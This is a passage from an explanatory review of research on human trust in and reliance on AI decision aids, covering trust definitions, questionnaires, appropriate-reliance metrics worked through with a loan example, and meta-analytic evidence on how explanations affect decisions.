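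An explanation can supply this kind of knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, but whose explanations show which types of case it tends to get right. Users can then anticipate when the model will be correct, even though the explanations do not make it more accurate. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

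They add a condition that calibration lacks. Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in how well the system can keep its contract would, at least in theory, change the trust. Suppose the officer expects the model to be right 80 per cent of the time because its screens look expensive. If that figure happens to be correct, the trust is calibrated but unwarranted. If the bank then retrains the model badly and its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the screens will look the same and the officer will still expect 80. Jacovi and colleagues use much the same example of an attractive interface. Good screens and good models may often go together, because a company with a large budget can produce both, but the screens do not make the model accurate.

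This suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues describe. The researcher measures people's trust, secretly makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. But people also need a chance to notice the change in the system. Borrowers can take years to default, so a loan officer's trust might stay the same for months after the model got worse, even if it rested entirely on the model's record. In a short experiment, that trust could wrongly appear unwarranted.

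Warranted trust can come from seeing how a system reasons or how well it performs. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind *intrinsic* and compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. Users must understand the system's actual reasoning and recognise it as good, so they need some idea beforehand of what good reasoning in the field looks like. A lay user may be able to read a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease, for example, without knowing whether its questions are the right ones. The second kind, *extrinsic* trust, is like trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It can come from test results, experience with the system in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined it, and it is only as good as its source.

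This distinction matters for tailoring. The loan officer knows what sound lending looks like and can gain or lose intrinsic trust by reading the model's reasons. Nadia may not know whether 11 points for £14,000 of debts is reasonable. When deciding whether to trust the model, she may find its error rate for people like her more useful than any simplified version of its reasoning.

### Whether software can be trusted at all

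Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to trust in a party that seems to act with volition. A default model has no will of its own, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can really trust it. Everett and colleagues report that, for these philosophers, trusting someone means expecting them to act out of good will or to respond to a commitment. They also quote one critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". If a friend promises Nadia a loan and then backs out, she can feel betrayed because the friend knew she was counting on the money. The model has no such knowledge. Scharowski and colleagues summarize the argument that we can only rely on objects, because objects do not understand that we are vulnerable and so cannot intentionally betray us.

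The philosophers in this argument use "rely" to mean depending on something without expecting good will from it, as one depends on a chair, while psychologists use it to mean following advice. The officer who is sure that the fraud checker works but leaves it off has an attitude that is neither trust in the philosophers' sense nor reliance in the psychologists' sense. So even if the philosophers are right, researchers still have an attitude to study, although "confidence" might be a better name for it.

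Lee and See agree that automation has no intentions of its own, but in a sense it embodies the intentions of its designers, who built it for a purpose. Users may also attribute motives to a machine that speaks or otherwise resembles a person. Jacovi and colleagues build on this second point, using "trust" when the user attributes intent to the system and "reliance" when the user does not. Oddly, this means that two officers could have equal confidence in a model and act on it in the same way, yet only the one who thinks of it as a sort of colleague would count as trusting it.

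People seem to regard AI as a possible object of trust. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence of how people think and speak, but they can be mistaken about what AI is. Everett and colleagues accept this and treat whether AI can be a genuine partner in a trust relationship as a separate question.

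There is also a moral reason to avoid the word "trust". If a bank describes its model as trustworthy, applicants may blame the model for a bad decision instead of the people who chose to use it. Everett and colleagues report that participants in a simulated drone-strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. This shows an effect of the assistance but does not show that the word "trust" contributed to it.

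Part of the dispute is about which definition of trust to adopt. Software qualifies under Lee and See's definition, which requires only that the user expects help from the system, but not under one that requires good will. An account of trust as "anti-monitoring", which Ferrario and Loi (2022) apply to medical AI, seems to avoid the problem, because a doctor can watch a diagnostic tool closely or hardly at all, whatever the tool's nature. Still, the philosophers have identified a real risk, which is that a chatbot that explains a refusal in warm, apologetic language may lead Nadia to expect good will when the text gives her no evidence of any.

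### Trust in the people behind the system

The people who build and run a system do have intentions, and what looks like trust in the software may be trust in them. Lee and See's category of purpose allows for this. In one study they cite, operators who had read a description of what an automated system was for began with high trust in its purpose. People also trust engineers they have never met because they know that engineers are trained and regulated. Similarly, Nadia might accept a bank's model because a regulator supervises the bank, without thinking about the model itself.

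Whether trust in the makers is warranted, in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues, depends on how the makers' qualities affect the system. A bank's reputation for testing its models carefully is some evidence about its next model, but a reputation for friendly branches is not. Trust based on friendly branches would remain even if retraining made the model much worse.

Researchers running experiments can easily miss this source of trust or mistake it for trust in the software. Participants usually know that researchers are running the study, so some of the trust they report may be trust in the researchers. Benk and colleagues reviewed 1,156 articles on trust in AI from 2000 to 2023, but excluded studies that measured trust in something other than the AI, such as the organisation providing it. That was a reasonable limit, but it leaves out what may be the main reason many people accept a system.

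### Trust enforcement and trust empowerment

The people behind a system also choose what its users learn about it. Suppose the bank wants applicants to accept the model's decisions. It could truthfully tell them that the model is right on 70 of 80 salaried applicants and that a well-known university has audited it, but leave out the figure for the self-employed. This is *trust enforcement*, in which a designer shows people selected facts to produce trust. *Trust empowerment* means giving people what they need to decide for themselves whether to trust. To do this, the bank would publish both figures and tell self-employed applicants how to request a human review.

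Every explanation leaves something out, so whether one is manipulative depends on how the designer chooses what to include. A bank that practises empowerment includes facts that matter to the applicant's decision, even if they will lower trust. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a bank is empowering or manipulating applicants, because either policy could produce a short, reassuring letter. A regulator could learn more by comparing what the bank knew about the model's errors with what it told applicants.

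Jacovi and colleagues' account favours using explanations to empower users. They count an explanation as successful when it increases a user's distrust of an untrustworthy system, whereas a designer who judges explanations by average trust ratings would count it as a failure. Everett and colleagues have a related worry that developers could use certificates labelling a product "trustworthy AI" to create unwarranted trust, much as companies use vague environmental claims to sell ordinary products.

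Tailoring can serve either policy. The bank could use what it knows about Nadia to work out that she is self-employed and needs the 50 per cent figure, or to single her out as someone who should not see it.

### What studies mean by trust

Psychologists most often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, following Mayer and colleagues, while Lee and See's definition is among the most cited for AI, according to Everett and colleagues. Benk and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Vereschak and others of 83 articles on AI-assisted decisions from 2005 to 2020, which found that the articles adopted or adapted various definitions from the social sciences but did not properly build them into the experiments. This made the results hard to interpret and compare. For example, researchers may define trust in terms of vulnerability but then give participants a task in which they have nothing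 to lose.

In their review, Benk and colleagues included any study that used the word "trust" for what it measured, whether that was an attitude, a belief, an intention or a behaviour. Questionnaires often combine several of these notions. Everett and colleagues point to a widely used one that includes both "The system is reliable", which concerns performance, and "The system has integrity", which concerns something closer to character.

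The stricter notions of trust also have problems. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. One of the early studies they describe defined calibration as the relation between a system's reliability and people's reliance on it, which leaves out attitudes. Jacovi and colleagues described research on unwarranted trust as underdeveloped, though they cited two experimental studies, one of which found that even data scientists are susceptible to it.

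These differences can make findings about explanations seem to conflict. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, and reported that highlighted words and example-based explanations increased trust, defined as the percentage of cases in which people followed the model's prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that explanations of a university admissions algorithm could improve understanding but did not affect trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. Both results could be true of the same explanation if it led people to follow the model more often without changing how they felt about the model. The same ambiguity affects averages across studies. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) calculated a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust from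 90 studies.

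## How trust and reliance are measured

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do with a system's advice.

### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, that people agree or disagree with. The Trust Scale for the AI Context, which its designers recommend for research on explainable AI, has eight items. People answer each one on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A loan officer who has used the bank's default model for a few months might fill it in like this:

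| Item, in short | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident that the model works well | 4 | 4 |
| Its outputs are very predictable | 4 | 4 |
| It is very reliable and always correct | 3 | 3 |
| I feel safe relying on it for the right answers | 4 | 4 |
| It works very quickly | 5 | 5 |
| I am wary of it | 2 | 4 |
| It does the task better than a novice would | 4 | 4 |
| I like using it to make decisions | 4 | 4 |
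| Total | | 32 |

Agreeing with the sixth item indicates less trust, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 before adding up the points. Totals range from 8 to 40. Some researchers instead report the average per item, here 4.0 out of 5, which contains the same information.

Some of these items measure calibrated trust poorly. If the officer knows that the model is right on 80 of 100 applications, the correct response to the third item is to disagree, so accurate knowledge of the model lowers the score, while a faster computer would raise it. The officer's total of 32 out of 40 also does not mean that the officer expects the model to be right 80 per cent of the time. No total corresponds to a particular accuracy, so a single score cannot show whether someone trusts a system too much or too little.

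Mehrotra and colleagues' review found that the most common way around this is to vary how reliable the system is and check whether trust scores change with it. In one experiment they describe, participants used systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. This method shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether it is at the right level. For example, if average scores rose from 12 to 14 when a nearly perfect system became perfect, users would still trust it far too little.

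The eight-item scale takes most of its items from older questionnaires, and its designers did not publish a test of the new combination. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested it on 1,485 people living in the United States. They also tested the most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI, a 12-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems in general.

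Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked properly and the other failed. The faulty chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the faulty car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in both questionnaires after each video.

The eight-item scale did well. Converted to totals out of 40, average scores were about 28 for the working chatbot and 14 for the faulty one, and about 25 and 13 for the two cars. People who agreed with one item also tended to agree with the others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95. Scharowski and colleagues also used factor analysis, which looks for underlying quantities that could explain the pattern of answers. A single quantity explained the answers to the eight items reasonably well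 in all four scenarios.

This is good evidence that the scale can distinguish a working system from a broken one, but few experiments on explanations involve such a large contrast. Researchers usually want to know whether one explanation produces more trust than another explanation of the same model, and the scale may or may not be sensitive enough for that. The participants also had nothing to lose if the chatbot was wrong, and they only watched the systems, although the scale is meant for people who have used a system for some time.

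Even so, a tested questionnaire is better than the alternatives. Many researchers ask a single question or write their own items for one study, which makes their results hard to compare with anyone else's. Others reword a tested scale, often without checking that it still works.

### Distrust

Five of the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' scale are negative, such as "The AI is deceptive". Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust is the opposite of trust, so a researcher could reverse the scores on the negative items and add up all 12. But a single underlying quantity poorly explained the answers that Scharowski and colleagues collected, and two quantities, trust and distrust, explained them better.

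The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.67. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the correlation would be −1 with perfect measurement, or about −0.91 given how consistent the two sets of items were. Distrust correlated with negative feelings (0.46) but only weakly with positive ones (−0.14), while trust correlated with both (0.40 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones).

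If trust and distrust are separate, a single total score can hide important differences between people. Suppose Nadia, who had never heard of the bank's model before it turned her down, answers 3 to every item because she has no basis for an opinion, and scores 24. A loan officer who knows the model well, and trusts it for salaried applicants but distrusts it for the self-employed, might also answer 3 throughout as a compromise and score 24. With separate scores, Nadia would be low on both trust and distrust, and the officer could be high on both.

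Scharowski and colleagues consider this a shortcoming of the eight-item scale, since one purpose of an explanation is to make people distrust an untrustworthy system. The scale's only negative item, about being wary, does not make up for it. In the 12-item scale, the same item was related about equally to trust and to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend dropping that item and the one about being familiar with the AI from the 12-item scale, then calculating separate trust and distrust scores from the remaining ten.

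The evidence that trust and distrust are separate quantities is not conclusive. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively, so part of the split may come from how people respond to negative statements. Even the shortened version fitted the answers well in only one of the four scenarios, the faulty chatbot. Scharowski and colleagues say that their design cannot settle whether trust has one dimension or two, and they call for better distrust items. They cite an estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on human–AI interaction measured distrust.

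### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

A researcher needs only the final decisions to calculate how often people agree with a system. However, people often agree because they would have made the same decision anyway. If a loan officer and a model both predict that an applicant with no debts and a large salary will repay, the officer has not necessarily relied on the model.

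To separate coincidence from influence, researchers use a two-step protocol, which they borrowed from psychological research on human advisers. The participant makes a decision, sees the advice, and then makes a final decision. The researcher can then calculate how often people change their minds when the advice contradicts them:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ first decisions that differed from the advice

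For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues recommended in an earlier paper as a measure of reliance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer reads Nadia's file and puts her risk of default at 15 per cent, then sees the model's estimate of 31 per cent and settles on 27. That is a move of 12 points out of a possible 16, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a change of one point can then take the score from 0 to 1, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

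The two-step protocol could understate how much people rely on a model at work, because it makes them decide before they see the model's recommendation. A loan officer at a bank may see the recommendation as soon as the file opens. Deciding first makes people think about the case on their own, and they may then defend their first answer out of pride.

None of these three measures depends on whether the advice is right. An officer who revises an estimate from 15 to 27 per cent after seeing the model's estimate of 31 per cent has the same weight of advice whether the model is accurate or badly wrong.

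### Two ratios and a worked example

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that take the correctness of the advice into account. Both use only the cases in which the user's first decision differs from the advice. When the two agree and the user keeps the answer, Schemmer and colleagues argue, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgement. The ratios are

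relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose User A and User B each look at 100 past loans and decide whether the borrower repaid. An AI then advises them, and they keep their first answer whenever it agrees. Because there are only two possible answers, when a user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

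| Right at first | Cases | Right in the end, User A | Right in the end, User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Only the user | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

User A corrects 21 of 30 wrong answers, a relative AI reliance of 0.70, and keeps 4 of 10 right answers, a relative self-reliance of 0.40. User B has a relative AI reliance of 0.60 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70. Each user would have got 60 cases right alone, gets 75 right with advice, and would have got 80 right by copying the AI every time. Someone who always knew whom to believe would have got 90 right.

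The next table compares the two users with someone who always follows the AI and someone who never switches. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong advice that becomes the user's final decision, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that the user rejects.

| Measure | User A | User B | Always follows | Never switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 81% | 100% | 60% |
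| Switch rate | 67.5% | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 11% | 15% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |

The bank cares most about accuracy, but a researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the two users behave alike. User A gives up six right answers after wrong advice, compared with three for User B, but User B offsets this advantage by missing more of the AI's good advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that it may be ethically worse to be led into a mistake than to persist in one, in which case User B's pattern is better.

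User A appears more reliant on the AI by both the agreement rate and the switch rate, but the switch rate is more sensitive to differences in reliance. Someone who never switches still agrees with the AI in 60 per cent of cases, so the agreement rate in this task can vary only from 60 to 100 per cent, while the switch rate can vary from 0 to 100 per cent. Neither rate shows whether the user switched in the right cases.

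Over-reliance and under-reliance depend on correctness, but they don't separate the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. The person who never switches has an over-reliance of 50 per cent despite taking no advice, because the AI happened to make the same mistake as they did in 10 cases. Anyone who keeps their answer when the AI agrees would have an over-reliance of at least 50 per cent in this task.

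The two ratios avoid this problem, and their sum measures how well someone tells good advice from bad. For a person who switches at random, the ratios add up to 1 on average, however often that person switches. Switching at random in 60 per cent of disagreements, for example, would give an average of 0.60 on relative AI reliance and 0.40 on relative self-reliance. User A's ratios add up to 1.10 and User B's to 1.30, so User B is much better at picking which advice to take. A random switcher who changed answers as often as User A would get 73.5 cases right on average, only 1.5 fewer than User A. One who switched as often as User B would average 70.5, 4.5 fewer than User B.

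User B nevertheless does no better overall, because a correct switch is available three times as often as a correct refusal:

accuracy = (50 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance) ÷ 100

With a relative AI reliance of 0.60, User B would reach only 78 per cent even if they held firm in the other ten cases. So better judgement about individual cases does not guarantee better results if the person switches too rarely. The formula also shows why one ratio is of little use without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, relative AI reliance was higher with explanations containing examples than with feature-based ones, but relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation.

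A single combined figure can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the results were split by whether the advice was right, there was no sign that explanations helped people reject wrong advice. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

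The ratios also have weaknesses. They leave out 60 of the 100 cases, and User A's relative self-reliance is based on only ten. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.17 to 0.69 for User A's 4 out of 10 and about 0.40 to 0.89 for User B's 7 out of 10, so the two users might not really differ. Researchers can get more precise figures by pooling many participants, but this does not help if the AI is almost always right, because then hardly any cases test self-reliance. They could choose cases on which the AI makes more mistakes than usual, but participants would then get worse advice than the real AI gives.

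Lucky guesses also count as right first decisions. A user who knew the answer in 20 of the 100 cases and guessed the other 80 would get 60 right on average, the same as Users A and B. It is sensible to drop a guess when an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees, but doing so lowers relative self-reliance whenever the guess was right. Asking people how confident they are in their first answer would help separate answers they knew from lucky guesses.

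### Competing views of appropriate reliance

Researchers use several standards for appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. They searched two databases for work from 2018 onwards, most recently in December 2025, and started from 729 results.

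They distinguish three views. Ten of the studies take the *traditional* view, which judges the final decision against the advice and ignores the user's first answer. Another ten take the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take the *dominance* view, which comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues (2023) and concerns whether a technology's influence on the user is beneficial or harmful. Here is how each view classifies the outcomes in the worked example:

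| User's first answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
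| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

When a user corrects a mistake after getting good advice, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but a beneficial kind of over-reliance under the dominance view. A reader who compares "over-reliance" across studies without checking the definitions could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

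Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in two different ways within one paper. In their comparison of the three views, over-reliance under the traditional view includes every wrong piece of advice that a user follows. The formula in their appendix includes only right answers that the user abandoned, divided by all disagreements. User A's over-reliance is 80 per cent by the first definition and 15 per cent (6 of 40) by the second. Two other formulas in the appendix contain slips: the fraction for weight of advice is upside down, and relative self-reliance has the same numerator and denominator, which would make it 1 for everybody.

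Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about what "appropriate" reliance means. Wang and others (2008), cited by Schemmer and colleagues, judged reliance by its effect on performance. If a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 50 per cent, they thought it appropriate to always follow the machine. By this standard, Users A and B should both copy the AI every time, since that would raise their accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. But someone who does this fails every test of self-reliance under the case-by-case standard.

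Schemmer and colleagues' answer depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. If the errors are random, nobody can spot them, and the best policy is to follow the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. If the errors have a pattern, such as more mistakes about self-employed applicants, people can learn when to overrule the AI, and the two together may do better than either alone. The ratios are meant for patterned errors. If an experimenter scatters wrong advice at random, nothing in the advice shows participants that it is wrong, so it is unfair to criticise them for accepting it unless they know the subject well enough to judge for themselves.

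Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, mainly crowdworkers, and about 45 per cent of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. A crowdworker who sees a loan file for the first time has little reason to stick to their first answer when the AI disagrees, whereas a loan officer with twenty years' experience may have very good reason to. Results from novices may therefore underestimate how often experts reject an AI's advice, whether it is wrong or right.

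The studies also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance (thirteen studies versus eight). This matters because the easiest way to reduce one is often to increase the other. If a stern warning made User A ignore the AI altogether, over-reliance would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, and a researcher who measured only over-reliance could report success. But under-reliance would rise from 11 to 37.5 per cent, and accuracy would fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

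Behavioural measures were less common in the earlier literature. Of the 65 papers on appropriate trust from 2012 to June 2022 that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 26 per cent used behavioural measures, about 40 per cent used self-reports, and about 20 per cent combined the two. The rest were theoretical. Comparing these figures with Raees and Papangelis's review does not show that behavioural measures have since become dominant, because that review included only studies that used them.

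Mehrotra and colleagues also found that about 78 per cent of the user studies involved some risk to participants, usually of losing points or part of a bonus. The task itself was dangerous in only one study, where participants took apart traction batteries, the kind that power electric vehicles. About two-thirds of the studies recruited non-experts.

Every measure of appropriate reliance also requires the researcher to know the right answer. Experiments on loan decisions are therefore limited to people who received a loan, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single right answer. A chatbot user may also accept half of a paragraph and rewrite the rest, which is neither following nor rejecting the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis describe metrics for this kind of output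 as highly underexplored, although many people now use chatbots more than any other form of AI.

### Why trust scores predict behaviour poorly

Researchers often measure trust to predict reliance, so it matters how closely the two are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how far people said they would rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people in the more trusting half would also be in the half that followed the advice more, compared with 50 if the measures were unrelated. A correlation of this size is useful for comparing large groups but not for predicting what one loan officer will do.

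The correlation with use of the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, perhaps because those who doubt a system check it more, or because checking reveals its mistakes.

One reason for the gap is that reliance also depends on circumstances such as time pressure and risk. Self-confidence matters too, as Scharowski and colleagues note in their earlier paper. If two officers both think the model is good, the one who considers herself better will overrule it, while her less confident colleague will follow it.

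A questionnaire total also doesn't show whether the officer trusts the AI more for some kinds of case than others, such as salaried versus self-employed applicants, so researchers cannot use it to predict which recommendations the officer will reject. About a third of the user studies in Mehrotra and colleagues' review measured trust only once, so they would have missed any change as people gained experience.

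Some of the gap comes from how trust and reliance are measured. Trust scores include items about speed and enjoyment, which have little to do with whether the advice is right. When a participant sees only ten or twenty cases, their agreement rate depends partly on chance. In the worked example, 60 per cent agreement was guaranteed before anyone took any advice, which leaves less behaviour for trust to predict. This kind of noise lowers the correlation, so 0.425 may understate how closely trust and reliance are connected.

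Even with better measurement, trust scores would not be a good guide to *appropriate* reliance, because someone who trusts an AI more will tend to accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. This raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance. A move from User B's pattern to User A's would be consistent with a rise in trust, but accuracy would stay at 75 per cent.

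## What explanations do to trust and to decisions

People tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis tested the common assumption that explainability inherently raises trust. They found a moderate correlation and concluded that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it.

A correlation between explainability and trust may mean that explanations raise trust, or that people who find a system clear also trust it. In an experiment on car prices, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026, *Unveiling the hidden layer*) gave 102 people an AI's advice with explanations and 98 people the advice alone. Participants' ratings of the AI's transparency correlated at 0.77 with their ratings of its competence. Actually receiving explanations correlated with perceived competence at only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Someone who likes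 a system may call it both clear and competent. To the extent that a pooled figure includes surveys of people's impressions, it will overstate how much explanations themselves raise trust.

### Average effects on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles containing 33 experiments. In all of them, people chose between two options, such as whether a review was genuine, and different participants saw different kinds of support. The outcome was the share of correct decisions. These are the standardised mean differences:

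| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

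Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself. A randomly chosen person with explained advice would outperform a randomly chosen person without advice about 64 per cent of the time, but would outperform someone with unexplained advice only about 53 per cent of the time. If loan officers who see only the model's recommendation make 75 per cent of decisions correctly, with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding explanations would raise that to 75.9 per cent, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations.

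Even this estimate may be too high, because the benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Risk of bias is the risk that flaws in a study's design or reporting distorted its result, for example because the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups. When Haag left out the four high-risk experiments, the estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. Some of the 17 low-risk experiments also had a weakness, since Haag counted an experiment as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance. The interval reaches 0.14, so a small average benefit is still possible, but a large one is ruled out.

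The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first differs significantly from zero, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The result for counterfactuals is also weak evidence of their value to Nadia, the refused loan applicant, because she wants to know what to change before she applies again, whereas these participants had to classify something immediately. Haag excluded experiments in which people received an explanation after one decision to help them with later ones.

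The details of an explanation may matter more than its type. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals with a range of values relied on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw counterfactuals with a single value did not. The effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key facts about the cases, because all the groups followed the AI most of the time. The experiment didn't measure whether people's reliance was appropriate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, comes closer to measuring that. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent.

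These averages don't show whether banks should tailor explanations. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points for half of all loan officers and lowers it by 5 points for the other half. Every large experiment would find an average effect of about zero, but a bank that knew which officers benefited could raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points by showing the explanation only to them. Experiments would also find an average of about zero if the explanation had no effect on anyone. Similarly, three types of explanation could tie because each suits different people or because none helps much.

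The disagreement between studies doesn't settle the question either, because studies differ in their tasks and systems as well as their participants. In Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations, about 50 per cent of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Removing five unusual results out of 68 reduced this to 15 per cent. Most of the experiments therefore found fairly similar average effects, but the people within each experiment could still have differed widely.

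### Explanations of wrong answers

Averaging results over right and wrong advice can also hide opposite effects. If an explanation makes people accept advice more readily, it helps them when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than judging each one on its content. When the model was wrong, they did best with the kinds of support they liked and trusted least.

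Large language models make this problem more pressing because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect on 125 people who had finished high school. Each participant judged answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model released in early 2025, to eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants received a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems were hard enough that most participants could not check the answers themselves.

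There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before its answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
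|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. These figures do not really support the paper's conclusion that both kinds of explanation persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the main text reports no significance tests.

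The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3 per cent for people who saw only the answer, higher than in any group with an explanation, and 40.9 per cent for people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer-only group did badly because they knew too little to tell right answers from wrong. But the other groups knew no more, so every kind of explanation seems to have helped a little on this measure. The summaries also moved both acceptance rates in the right direction, although the paper says that only the two-sided arguments did.

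More worryingly, none of the explanations helped much. The best groups got about 60 per cent of their judgements right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When shown traces, participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Which explanation is best also depends on how often the model is wrong. The experimenters chose an error rate of one-half so that mistakes would not be rare. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, people with traces would judge about 74 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 67 per cent for two-sided arguments and 60 per cent for the bare answer. People with two-sided arguments would still accept fewer wrong answers, which may matter more if one bad answer does a lot of damage.

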